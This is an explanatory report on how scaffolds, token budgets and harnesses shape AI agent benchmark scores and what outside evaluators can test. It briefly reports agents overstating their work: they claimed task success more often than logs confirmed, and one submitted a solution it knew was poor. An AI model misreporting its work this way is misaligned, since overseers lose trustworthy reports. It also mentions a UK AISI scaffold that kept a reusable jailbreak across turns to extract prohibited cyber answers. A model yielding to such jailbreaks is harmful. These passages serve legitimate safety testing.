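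A good scaffold doesn't rescue every model, though. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% with Claude Code, at a cost of $332.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues later reanalysed HAL's data on 18 models. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and harmed others. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on using HAL's general scaffold as the baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely tailored to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

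They also speculate that Claude Code does so well because Anthropic can train its models inside it and adjust both together. HAL's data can't confirm this. If it is true, even a well-written shared scaffold from a third party would put such a model at a disadvantage.

### What the model may remember on ARC-AGI-3

One of the largest published score gaps comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two setups, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize calls both harnesses, but they work as scaffolds because they control what the model can remember.

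With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue without losing the important parts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
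|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each setup and come from different reasoning settings. The gap between the setups is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort affects the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter.

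OpenAI had found the likely cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

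Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is still very large, but it is 55 points instead of 92.

ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which is consistent but doesn't affect all models equally. A model that learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more points than one that writes everything important in its notes.

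### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds of its own. One is a ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has an advisor that suggests a strategy, several actors that propose actions and several raters that pick the best one. In February 2026, METR published a check on whether using these scaffolds underestimates the models, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into Claude Code and Codex. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor. Claude Code can also start sub-agents to search code or plan.

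METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex. Each model had the same tasks and token budget in both scaffolds, with 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. A researcher then read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse, to check for technical causes. In some cases, the scorer had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them.

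METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates the time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, so Triframe did somewhat better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Less formal tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvement either.

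These numbers are good evidence that commercial scaffolds wouldn't greatly increase METR's estimates. They don't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because a lack of significance can also mean that the test was too noisy to detect a moderate difference. METR's scaffolds also had a small advantage, because METR compared each commercial scaffold with the better of its own two for that model. Preliminary runs had suggested that this was ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5.

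The result surprised people who used these products every day and had seen their work speed up. In April 2026, critics argued that METR's chart understated current abilities because, they said, METR hadn't tested Claude Code or Codex. They corrected that claim after learning about the scaffold comparison. They also complained that METR has too few long tasks and therefore very wide uncertainty ranges, which is also true of the scaffold comparison.

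METR suggests its tasks don't suit products designed for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus in Claude Code sometimes noticed at the last step of a plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra prompting, such as discouraging the agents from giving up early, could moderately improve both products' performance. It also thinks its own integrations with them were still rough.

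### Why the studies disagree

The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that a scaffold matters most when it leaves out something the model needs. In those games, the model learns the rules over many moves, so losing its earlier reasoning greatly hurts its performance. Other long tasks can have the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better in simulated cyberattacks when its scaffold uses compaction. Compaction is unnecessary when a task fits easily in the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once.

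The harness's effect on the score probably also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and an agent can do much of that work with a command line. GAIA requires web research, and giving the agent a browser instead of a search tool can change whether it finds the page it needs. The refund agent depends even more on its own tools, so the results of a study of coding agents may hardly apply to it.

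The scaffold's effect also depends on the model, because newer models often need less help. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives reported scores for GPT-4o on software problems that range from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 76.8% with the tiny mini-SWE-agent. The survey concludes that a more complex scaffold isn't necessarily better. However, Starace's results for Opus on GAIA are a reason not to assume that scaffolds will stop mattering.

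Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure performance. *Beyond Final Scores* gave each agent three attempts. When only the best attempt counted, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the three attempts changed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi. A scaffold can therefore make an agent more consistent without making it capable of much more. The average is the more relevant measure for a shop, which issues each refund only once.

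Many comparisons also don't measure how much scores vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measures this by running the same model in the same scaffold repeatedly. It still finds real scaffold effects for some pairings, but which scaffold is better depends on the model. It also cites a benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. The spread of twelve results would normally be about 1.4 times the spread of five, but here it is 3.4 times as large. This suggests that the model mattered more than the scaffold on that benchmark. Most of the benchmark's results came from single runs, so part of the 4.9-point difference may be noise.

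The most worrying result in that paper is that one agent scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is larger than every scaffold effect described above except those on ARC-AGI-3 with little or no reasoning. A poor score for an unfamiliar agent may therefore reflect a hasty adapter, and an evaluator should rule this out before blaming the scaffold or the model.

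### How much budget to allow

A token limit that is too low can make a capable agent look weak. OpenAI cites a test by UK AISI in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so that result is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

More tokens don't always improve the score. METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it repeated the Opus test with 32 million, four times the original budget. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. On HAL, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

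An evaluator can check whether the token limit matters without rerunning every test. METR plots what the score would have been at each smaller budget, counting runs that hadn't finished by then as failures. If the curve flattens well before the limit, the budget is probably large enough. A sudden rise near the end may mean the agent is running out of tokens and rushing to submit its work.

Equal token budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes two scaffolds that ran the same model on a terminal benchmark. The one that scored 52.1% read 65 times as many tokens as the one that scored 57.8%. A tight token limit would have penalised the lower-scoring scaffold heavily, while a time limit might not have. For a company choosing an agent, a dollar limit and the cost per success are usually the most relevant. If one attempt costs $2 and succeeds 40% of the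 time, a success costs $5 on average, provided the company can tell which attempts succeeded.

### Which claim the test should support

In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that evaluators first decide what kind of claim they want to make and then choose the scaffold. It distinguishes three kinds:

| Claim | Recommended setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Best capability:** a system can do a certain type of task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose | Why this setup is a credible stand-in for such a user, and what it cost |
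| **Comparison:** one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a small set chosen in advance | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| **Safeguards:** protections withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack from the relevant kind of adversary | The attack method, the protections tested and the effort allowed |

The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 is reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions, but poor for finding the most that Astra can do. This distinction resolves part of the dispute about the benchmark. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example of a fixed setup suited to comparisons.

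Testing safeguards may require a scaffold that nobody would use for ordinary work. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted a reusable jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns. With it, they got prohibited answers to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who typed ordinary requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

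OpenAI says that optimising a separate scaffold for each task and system would be the ideal way to draw out the most capability, but that this is currently impractical. Six tasks and ten systems would require 60 scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the easier method of trying several existing scaffolds and reporting the best result. This overstates performance somewhat, because the best score is partly due to luck. If three equally good scaffolds each attempt 100 tasks at a true success rate of 50%, the best of the three scores will be about 4 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

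OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators apply its advice. It asks them to run its models at least once in Codex, and recommends Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI has optimised it for its own models. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI similarly advises developers to use its programming interface. But it also calls for stronger tests of dangerous abilities, which could make its models look riskier and delay their release, so its advice isn't purely self-serving.

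Codex also doesn't seem to give every OpenAI model an advantage over every rival. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Codex and Claude Code and found that neither scaffold was consistently better. An evaluator who compares models in Codex can still repeat some tests in a second scaffold to see whether the ranking holds.

### Replacing the scaffold or leaving it in place

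When the HAL team ran models in its general scaffold, it evaluated them with HAL's prompts and tools. The same is true of METR's ReAct loop and ARC Prize's Standard harness. This is a sensible way to compare models, but replacing a third-party agent's scaffold changes what is being tested. If an evaluator runs the model from the shop's refund agent in τ-bench's scaffold, the evaluator learns little about the agent that serves the shop's customers and would miss, for example, a mistake in the shop's prompt.

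An evaluation harness can run an agent without replacing its scaffold. HAL's `run` function can start a complete agent, and Harbor can install one in a container. METR's comparison used the same infrastructure, tasks and scoring for all four scaffolds, including the two commercial ones. The performance lost with a common scaffold is therefore not a reason to reject a common evaluation harness, as long as the harness doesn't change each agent's prompts, tools and control loop.

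Evaluators often make small changes to a scaffold even when they mean to leave it intact. METR told Claude Code and Codex how many tokens they had left and added retries for requests that timed out. Such changes may help an agent, while turning off its requests for confirmation or removing the user it expects may hurt it. The evaluator can check the overall effect by rerunning a few dozen tasks through the agent's normal interface and reading the runs for tasks that the agent passes in only one of the two setups.

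Leaving scaffolds in place also makes the results harder to explain. If one coding agent scores 10 points more than another, the cause may be its model, its scaffold or how well they fit together. A buyer doesn't need to know which, because the buyer gets the whole product. But if the shop wants to know whether a newer model would improve its refund agent, it should first test that model in the same scaffold, then adjust the prompts for it and test again.

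An outside evaluator can't choose the harness for the hosted browsing agent, because the vendor controls both the model and the scaffold. The score therefore applies to the product as it was on the day of the test, and the evaluator should publish that date, the subscription plan and any settings the product offers.

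## Which kinds of agent a common harness can already test

An evaluator can run the same test on coding agents from competing companies with very little work per agent. An evaluator can also reuse a list of tasks across browsing agents, but someone has to keep the tasks up to date and find a way to operate each product. For refund agents from different companies, an evaluator can reuse little more than a list of risks.

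### Coding agents in a terminal

Terminal-Bench is the clearest working example of one harness that tests agents from several companies. Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced version 2.0 together with the Harbor harness in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. This version has 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI, each task has its own container, a human-written reference solution, and tests that check the container's final state.

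A common harness can test coding agents because they work through the command line. A coding agent has to read files and run commands to be useful to a programmer, so its builders have already written the interface that the test needs. One agent may change a file with its own editing tool and another by typing commands, but both leave the changed file on disk, where the grader can read it. The evaluator doesn't have to imitate any tools, because the container holds real compilers and databases. There is also no customer to simulate, and starting a new container resets the environment. Each agent still needs a short Harbor adapter.

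For version 2.0, an agent's builders could run the benchmark themselves. Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* tells them to make five attempts at every task and send the resulting files to the maintainers. Snorkel AI counts 142 published submissions. Version 2.1 is closer to a third-party evaluation, because a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the agents and verified the results. Its leaderboard has 13 entries from four agents: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the team's own Terminus-2. Six of the models appear both in their own company's agent and in Terminus-2:

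| Model | In its own company's agent | In Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% |

The margins of error are 2 to 3 points, so Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Fable 5 are tied. Gemini 3 Pro is the only one of the six that did better in Terminus-2, by 8 points.

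A shared test can still be unfair to some agents. Version 2.1 repaired 28 faulty tasks, and Snorkel AI gives scores before and after the repairs for seven models, each run in its own company's agent and in Terminus-2. The companies' agents gained 7.1 points on average, while Terminus-2 gained 2.5. With Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus-2 led Claude Code by 5 points before the repairs and trailed it by 6 afterwards. So the faults had lowered the scores of the companies' agents more than those of Terminus-2, the evaluator's own scaffold. Eight of the faulty tasks allowed too little time, memory or processing power, and the installed agents' own memory use may partly explain the difference. In other tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL.

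The best agents now solve most of these tasks. By October 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI had measured almost 88% for Claude Opus 5.5 on version 2.1, with GPT-6 Astra less than half a point behind, and had stopped running the benchmark on new models. Terminal-Bench 3.0, published in July 2026 with 74 tasks in seven domains, is much harder. The two best results were 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Version 3.0 also separates agents better. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, are 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0.

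The new tasks in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) go well beyond programming, into fields such as finance, accounting and engineering. Agents may have to produce an engineering drawing, a database snapshot or a musical score. The same harness can handle all of these because each result is a file. When the agent stops, Harbor copies its files into a second container, where the tests run, so the agent never shares a container with the tests. If a test turns out to be too strict, the team can regrade the saved files without paying for new runs.

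Even for the easiest kind of agent to test, a benchmark needs regular maintenance. Terminal-Bench 4.0, the latest version, has 66 tasks. It fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every recent model solved each time, two that models refused to do, two with solutions available online, and two with quality or compatibility problems.

Evaluators can't control some product settings. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, warns that some agents set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't see or correct. The Terminal-Bench team had to leave Grok 4.5 out of its cost comparison for version 3.0 because the agent that ran it, Cursor CLI, had a problem reporting costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and other model companies helped pay for the runs on version 4.0, which is a reason for some caution, but the tasks are public and anyone can repeat the runs.

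The scores apply to unattended work on a prepared task. They don't cover how well an agent works with a programmer who interrupts it, and they may not predict how well it does everyday jobs. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a competing benchmark, criticises existing terminal tests because their tasks often differ from what developers do. A company that wants to know whether Codex suits its own software should add a few dozen tasks from that software, which the same harness can run.

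### Browsing agents on live websites

Websites are also a common interface, since any agent with a browser can use them. But the evaluator doesn't control the sites, and may not control the browser either.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One task is to find used Audis made before 2015 and sort them by price. The researchers had to connect the agents in different ways:

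| Agent | Success rate, judged by people | How the researchers ran it |
|---|---|---|
| **SeeAct** | 30.7% | Automated browser, at most 25 steps |
| **Browser Use** | 30.0% | Automated browser, at most 25 steps |
| **Agent-E** | 28.0% | Automated browser, at most 25 steps |
| **Claude Computer Use 3.5** | 29.0% | Chrome on the researchers' computer |
| **Claude Computer Use 3.7** | 56.3% | Chrome on the researchers' computer, at most 50 steps, reasoning off |
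| **OpenAI Operator** | 61.3% | OpenAI's own remote browser, through its web interface |

Operator had no programming interface, so the researchers collected its actions and screenshots from the page customers see. SeeAct didn't return a final answer, and Operator didn't provide its intermediate reasoning. Only the task, the actions and the screenshots were available for all six agents, so the researchers judged every agent from those. At least two people labelled each of the 1,800 runs, and a third settled disagreements.

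Leaving out the final answers was also safer. Browser Use, for example, reported Hondas for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, that were actually in Wisconsin and California. A grader that relied on its answer would have counted this as a success.

The study is good evidence that outsiders can test a hosted browsing agent without the vendor's help, but weaker evidence of how the agents rank. Three of the agents were limited to 25 steps per task. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and an agent working at that pace would hit the limit on any task that takes a person ten or more steps. Of the 300 tasks, 74 take a person at least 11. The three agents also ran on GPT-4o, so their lower scores may reflect the model. The 5-point gap between Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 could easily be due to chance. Three of the researchers had helped to build SeeAct,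 which looks good in the comparison because most of the newer agents didn't beat it.

Labelling 1,800 runs by hand is too slow for regular use, so the team built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists a task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it reported differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. With GPT-4o, it put Operator's success rate at 71.8%, 10.5 points too high. An evaluator who uses such a judge should check it on each new agent, because its errors vary between agents.

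*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two of these scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. Those runs didn't include a hosted product.

### Blocked visitors and expired tasks

Xue and colleagues excluded websites with strong protection against automated visitors, because the agents couldn't have completed the tasks there. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out how often websites block agents, which customers care about. An agent that succeeds on 61% of accessible sites will be less useful if its owner's preferred shops block it.

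Tasks on live sites also expire. When the researchers checked 650 tasks from an earlier benchmark, 47% were impossible or had outdated reference solutions. Someone has to replace expired tasks regularly, and the replacements may be easier or harder than the originals.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examines how other teams dealt with these problems on WebVoyager, an older benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 websites. More than 75 of its tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Some teams changed the dates without explaining how, which matters because a date eight months ahead takes more clicks in a calendar than one next week. Others dropped tasks, from three in one evaluation to 55 in another. Two teams counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and most didn't report how they handled CAPTCHAs. The makers of Browser Use had people review only the runs that the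 automatic grader hadn't marked as successful, so the review could raise the score but not lower it.

Akkil and colleagues wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent gets another try only after an outside problem such as a website outage. They recommend running the tests from a US IP address, since sites can look different elsewhere. Two people applying the written criteria agreed on 95.9% of results.

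They then tested Operator, which succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. It succeeded every time on Apple's website and 35% of the time on Booking.com. Akkil's team had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted a correct answer from the wrong website as a failure, while OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated. Most of Akkil's team also worked for Emergence AI, which builds a competing web agent.

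Operator therefore has three published success rates, 61%, 69% and 87%, on broadly similar kinds of task. An outsider who reports one of these has to state the tasks, rules and dates it refers to. *CAP* (2026), another live benchmark, recommends publishing the evaluation date with every score. Its makers also write and test each task within about a week, so that the website has little time to change.

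Live tests also tend to avoid actions with lasting consequences. One WebVoyager task is to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, and Akkil's team changed this to "find" because the original wording suggested making a real reservation. A customer can learn from the resulting score how well an agent searches for hotels, but not whether it can safely pay for one.

### Browsing agents on copied websites

An evaluator can test agents on tasks such as buying things by building imitations of a shop, a forum or a travel site and restoring them to the same state before each trial. *WebArena* (2023) took this approach so that CAPTCHAs and changing pages wouldn't spoil comparisons over time.

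REAL, a benchmark from 2025, imitates eleven well-known kinds of website more closely. According to the survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), REAL loads a fixed snapshot of each site, checks the stored data with a script, and uses a language model to grade open-ended answers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a larger set of 1,800 tasks on ten websites. Each task has a fixed starting state, so the same actions always lead to the same result.

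The evaluator can also make a copied site record what happens on it. *WebPageBench* (2026) logs every action on the site and counts a task as successful if the log contains the required entries. It separately records whether the agent claims to have finished. Agents claimed success far more often than the log confirmed it, and the size of the gap depended on the harness. On somebody else's live website, an evaluator would have only the agent's claim and the visible page to judge by.

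A copied site usually works perfectly, unlike a real one. *WAREX* (2025) places a relay between the agent and the website that can introduce network failures, altered content or attacks. It was tested with agents released for WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager, without changing the code of the agents or the benchmarks. This is useful evidence that one tool can add the same faults to different tests, but it is less informative about unfamiliar agents, because the agents tested already worked with their benchmarks.

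Stable tests aren't necessarily accurate. Xue and colleagues compare WebArena's automatic checks with human judgements collected by another team. People judged Claude 3.7 successful in 55% of its runs and the open model Qwen2.5-VL in 33%. The automatic checks put those rates at 31% and 30%, reducing Claude's lead from 22 points to about one. Across all the models, the checks passed only 54% of the runs that people judged successful. An evaluator who controls the database still has to test the grader, as with any other environment.

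Copying enough websites is also difficult. Online-Mind2Web covers 136, and building convincing copies of them all would be a huge project. An agent that does well on ten copies could still fail on an unusual date picker on another site. A hosted agent's browser runs on the vendor's servers, so each copy needs a public internet address, and an agent that is wary of unfamiliar shops may treat the copy differently from the original.

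The best way to test the hosted browsing agent is to have it make purchases and other changes on copied sites, have it run searches on live ones, and report the two scores separately. If some searches work on both kinds of site, the evaluator can compare the results to see whether the copies are easier.

### Agents inside company systems

Two shops' refund agents have different tools, customers and policies, so they share nothing like the command line or the public web. A common harness can start and record the conversation, but the shop has to supply most of what is needed to judge the agent.

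Singapore's assurance pilot is the closest published case of outsiders testing many companies' systems, but only three of its 17 applications were agentic. Each application needed its own test, so the results can't be used to rank the applications.

Certification schemes try to standardize part of this work. One scheme for AI agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the vendor must meet more than 50 requirements, called controls, that cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC runs the technical tests, and an auditor chosen by the vendor collects evidence and writes the report.

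According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body that contributes to the standard, AIUC helps the client fix any gaps after the scope is settled. It then tests the live system for made-up answers, malicious instructions hidden in text, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. A full audit follows. Vendors presumably like this order because they can fix problems before they affect the result, but it means AIUC tests controls that it helped put in place.

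The auditing firm Sensiba describes a process in which an auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, so a buyer should ask to see the report. By contrast, BSI, the British standards organisation, audits only the client's policies, processes and other operational controls.

The table separates what AIUC-1 shares between clients from what each client needs anew:

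| Part of the scheme | Standard or specific to the client | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| **List of controls in six areas** | Standard | AIUC's partners and Zeltser |
| **Kinds of failure to test for** | Mostly standard | The scheme's partners only |
| **Which agent, tools and data the certificate covers** | Specific, and the vendor decides | Zeltser |
| **Review of code, settings and logs** | Standard requirement, specific work | Sensiba only |
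| **Thousands of hostile prompts** | Partly specific, since unsafe tool calls depend on the tools | Sensiba, for the number |
| **New technical tests every quarter and an audit every year** | Standard | AIUC's partners and Zeltser |

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares it to credit-rating agencies, which are also paid by the companies they rate and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives them a real incentive to be strict, but probably only about the kinds of harm the insurance covers, which may not include a shop losing customers because its agent is unhelpful.

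The scope also limits a certificate's value to a buyer. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and with which tools. If the refund agent gained the power to issue store credit after its last test, the certificate may not cover that tool. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and effects on society.

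In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its public registry of security information could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark makes certified vendors easier to find, but it isn't a second test of their agents.

A careful certification can support the claim that a particular version of the refund agent resisted certain attacks, but it leaves out much of what a shop needs to know, such as whether the agent applies a 30-day return limit correctly. Testing that requires the shop's policy and a test database. Two agents' certifications may also differ in scope, so a shop can't use them to decide which agent is better.

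### Personal assistants with lasting memory

Evaluators have used simulated apps, such as those in GAIA2 and *MCP-Persona*, to test much of what a personal assistant does in a single session. They can reuse these apps for any assistant that can connect to them, and graders can check which emails and appointments exist at the end.

Memory across sessions is harder to test with a common harness. At least one benchmark keeps an agent's state between the sessions of a single task, which works when the evaluator can save and restore that state. Simulated apps don't show how a finished product behaves when the vendor stores the product's memory on its own servers. None of these tests compares finished assistants from several vendors over weeks of use.

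Such a comparison could still use the same tasks for every assistant. Suppose the owner says in the first session that Priya is the accountant, mentions in the fourth that Tom has replaced her, and in the tenth asks the assistant to send an invoice to the accountant. The grader checks that the assistant emailed Tom and not Priya, which works whether the assistant keeps its memory in a text file or a database. Other tasks could ask the assistant to forget a fact, or check that it doesn't reveal one owner's information to another.

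The main obstacle is the number of sessions. Thirty tasks, each with ten sessions and run five times, require 1,500 sessions per assistant, or 125 hours at five minutes a session. A hosted assistant may also need 150 new accounts, one for each trial of each task. Running a task's ten sessions within an hour would save time, but some products might organise their memories overnight, and a fast test would miss that. An evaluator could run most tasks quickly and repeat a few over two weeks to see whether the results differ.

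### What can be shared for each kind of agent

The last column assumes that the evaluator has permission to test and can repeat each task several times.

| | Shared between agents | Built or adapted anew | Strongest claim an outsider can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent in a terminal** | Tasks, containers, graders and most of the recording | A short adapter, and settings for permissions and reasoning effort | This version passed a certain share of the tasks and did better or worse than other agents on the same ones |
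| **Hosted browsing agent, live websites** | Task list, scoring rules and, with checks, an automatic judge | A way to operate the product and capture screenshots; new dates and replacements for expired tasks | On these sites, from this country and on these dates, it completed a certain share of tasks, mostly searches |
| **Hosted browsing agent, copied websites** | Sites, tasks, starting data and graders | A way to operate the product, and a public address for the sites | It made the right changes in a certain share of tasks on these copies |
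| **Company's refund agent** | Kinds of risk, some hostile prompts and the audit procedure | Scope, tools, data, policy, tasks and graders | This configuration resisted these attacks and followed this company's policy in a certain share of cases |
| **Personal assistant with lasting memory** | Simulated mail and calendar, scripts for the sessions and graders | Connection, accounts, personal history and a way to clear the memory | It completed a certain share of single-session tasks, and it kept, updated or forgot these particular facts over these sessions |
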